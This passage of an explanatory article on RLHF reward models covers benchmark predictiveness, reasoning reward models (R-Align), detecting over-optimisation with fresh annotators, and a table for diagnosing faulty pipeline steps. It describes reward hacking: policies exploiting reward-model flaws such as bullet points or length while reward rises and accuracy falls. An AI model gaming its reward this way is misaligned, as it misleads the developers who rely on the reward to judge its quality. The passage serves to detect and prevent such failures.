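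Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the results. The scores predicted the results of PPO training, tested with 17 reward models, much less well. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests, and a DPO version reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, provided they suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompt. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model. Because the researchers measured quality with automatic tests,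 even the 0.87 correlation doesn't show that people would prefer the selected replies.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper failure with two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a reply. The two models scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including a pairwise version of RewardBench 2. The researchers used each model to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, coding and instruction following, while the other collapsed.

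The reasons differed more than the choices did. When the reward models picked the right reply, the reward model behind the collapse gave an unsound reason 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for the other model. For instance, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but give the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to add bullet points. However, the comparison covers only two reward models, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. A stated reason may also differ from what produced the choice, so controlled edits are still worth running.

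Researchers are trying to make benchmarks more predictive. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives less weight to ranking errors that wouldn't harm training. Benchmark scores then usually correlated better with the trained model's performance, though the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow an individual user's criteria, and reports that its scores match the policy model's quality more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. But no public benchmark contains the shop's refund policy, so the shop has to write a test for it.

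### Asking people who didn't supply the votes

During training, developers watch metrics that software can compute automatically. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training an open model, plots the training reward, the reward-model score on held-out prompts and the average length of replies. All three can look normal during over-optimisation because none includes a new human judgement.

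To add one, the shop saves the assistant at several points in training and has each version answer the same unused questions. New annotators compare these replies with the original assistant's, without knowing which is which. Refund staff check the facts in a random sample. Suppose each percentage below comes from 400 judgements:

| Training step | Average reward | New annotators prefer it to the original | Replies with correct facts |
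|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 80% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 61% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 64% | 74% |
| 1,500 | 2.0 | 55% | 66% |

The reward keeps rising, but people's preference falls by 9 points between steps 1,000 and 1,500, about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference. Accuracy starts to fall earlier, while the replies are still at least as popular as before, so the annotators are missing errors. The shop should use the version from step 500. Without the fact checks, it would probably have chosen step 1,000.

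If the shop asked its original annotators to do this on their original screen, most would skip the policy page again and report that the assistant had improved. The test would then contain the same mistake as the objective, so the two would agree.

Hiring new people may not fix this if the screen still hides the policy page behind a link. The shop can randomly assign both original and new annotators to the old screen or to one that shows the policy beside the replies. It could also test the claim-by-claim display that Shi describes. If 70% of both groups choose reply B on the old screen and 20% do on the new one, the screen caused the error. If the original annotators choose B 70% of the time on both screens and the new annotators choose it 20% of the time, the cause is more likely something about the original group, such as its training or habits.

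The shop should also repeat the comparison under a second set of instructions. If the training labels came from people told to "pick the better reply," the shop might now ask, "Which reply would you send after checking the policy?" If the trained assistant wins 64% of comparisons under the first wording and 45% under the second, the improvement depends on what the first wording led people to reward. If it wins about 60% under both, the shop can be more confident that the wording didn't produce the improvement.

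### Finding the faulty step

Different faults can make a check fail in similar ways. To help tell them apart, each test in the table changes one step and keeps the others the same.

| Symptom | Likely faulty step | Test that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who check the policy reverse the annotators' votes | The question | Ask the same annotators whether the refund period is correct. If they now find the error, the original question didn't make them look. |
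| Annotators disagree and give different meanings of "better" | The instructions | Randomly assign two versions of the guidelines. If the clearer version brings the answers together, the wording was at fault. If not, people may simply have different tastes. |
| The reward model matches the majority, but one group of users consistently dislikes the results | Aggregation | Refit the model to each group's stored votes. If the separate models disagree with each other and predict their own groups better, pooling hid the difference. |
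| The votes favour correct replies, but the trained system doesn't reproduce that preference, or DPO makes the correct replies less probable | The loss | Keep the votes and starting model fixed and change only the loss. |
| Reward rises while new annotators' judgements get worse | Optimisation | Compare earlier versions trained with the same reward model. If one is better, stop sooner or strengthen the KL penalty. |
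| Approval rises from month to month, but factual accuracy doesn't | Influence on annotators | Mix old replies into the current batch without labelling them. If their ratings have changed too, so has the annotators' standard. If not, have staff check whether the new replies' errors are harder to notice. |

Testing the question and instructions first makes sense because mistakes there affect everything that follows. If most annotators never looked at the date, changing the loss only changes how faithfully the model reproduces their votes. Several steps can also fail together, as when strong optimisation exploits a small length bias in the reward model.

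### Whose judgement should count

These checks can show that two groups want different things, but not which group the assistant should follow. Movva and colleagues treated Chatbot Arena's votes against refusals as unsafe and reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs of replies where this pattern was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the right reply to 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing the votes raised this to 46.2% without clearly changing the model's other scores. It would also have changed Chatbot Arena's ranking of models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112 points and overtaking Gemini 1.5 Pro. There are good reasons to stop a model from writing harmful material, but the people who cast those votes may have meant them. The researchers replaced the voters' judgement with a different one, and the benchmark score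 improved because the benchmark's designers shared that second judgement.

When people's preferences differ, a developer can sometimes avoid choosing between them. On average, Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. An assistant can learn each person's taste in formatting at little risk, but a shop's assistant can't follow each customer's opinion of the refund period, because the shop has one policy.

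The shop's staff can settle whether a reply gives the right date. They have less authority over how much sympathy a customer should get, and the customers, the staff and the manager may disagree about that. The shop could measure this disagreement more precisely, but somebody there would still have to decide whose answer to train on.
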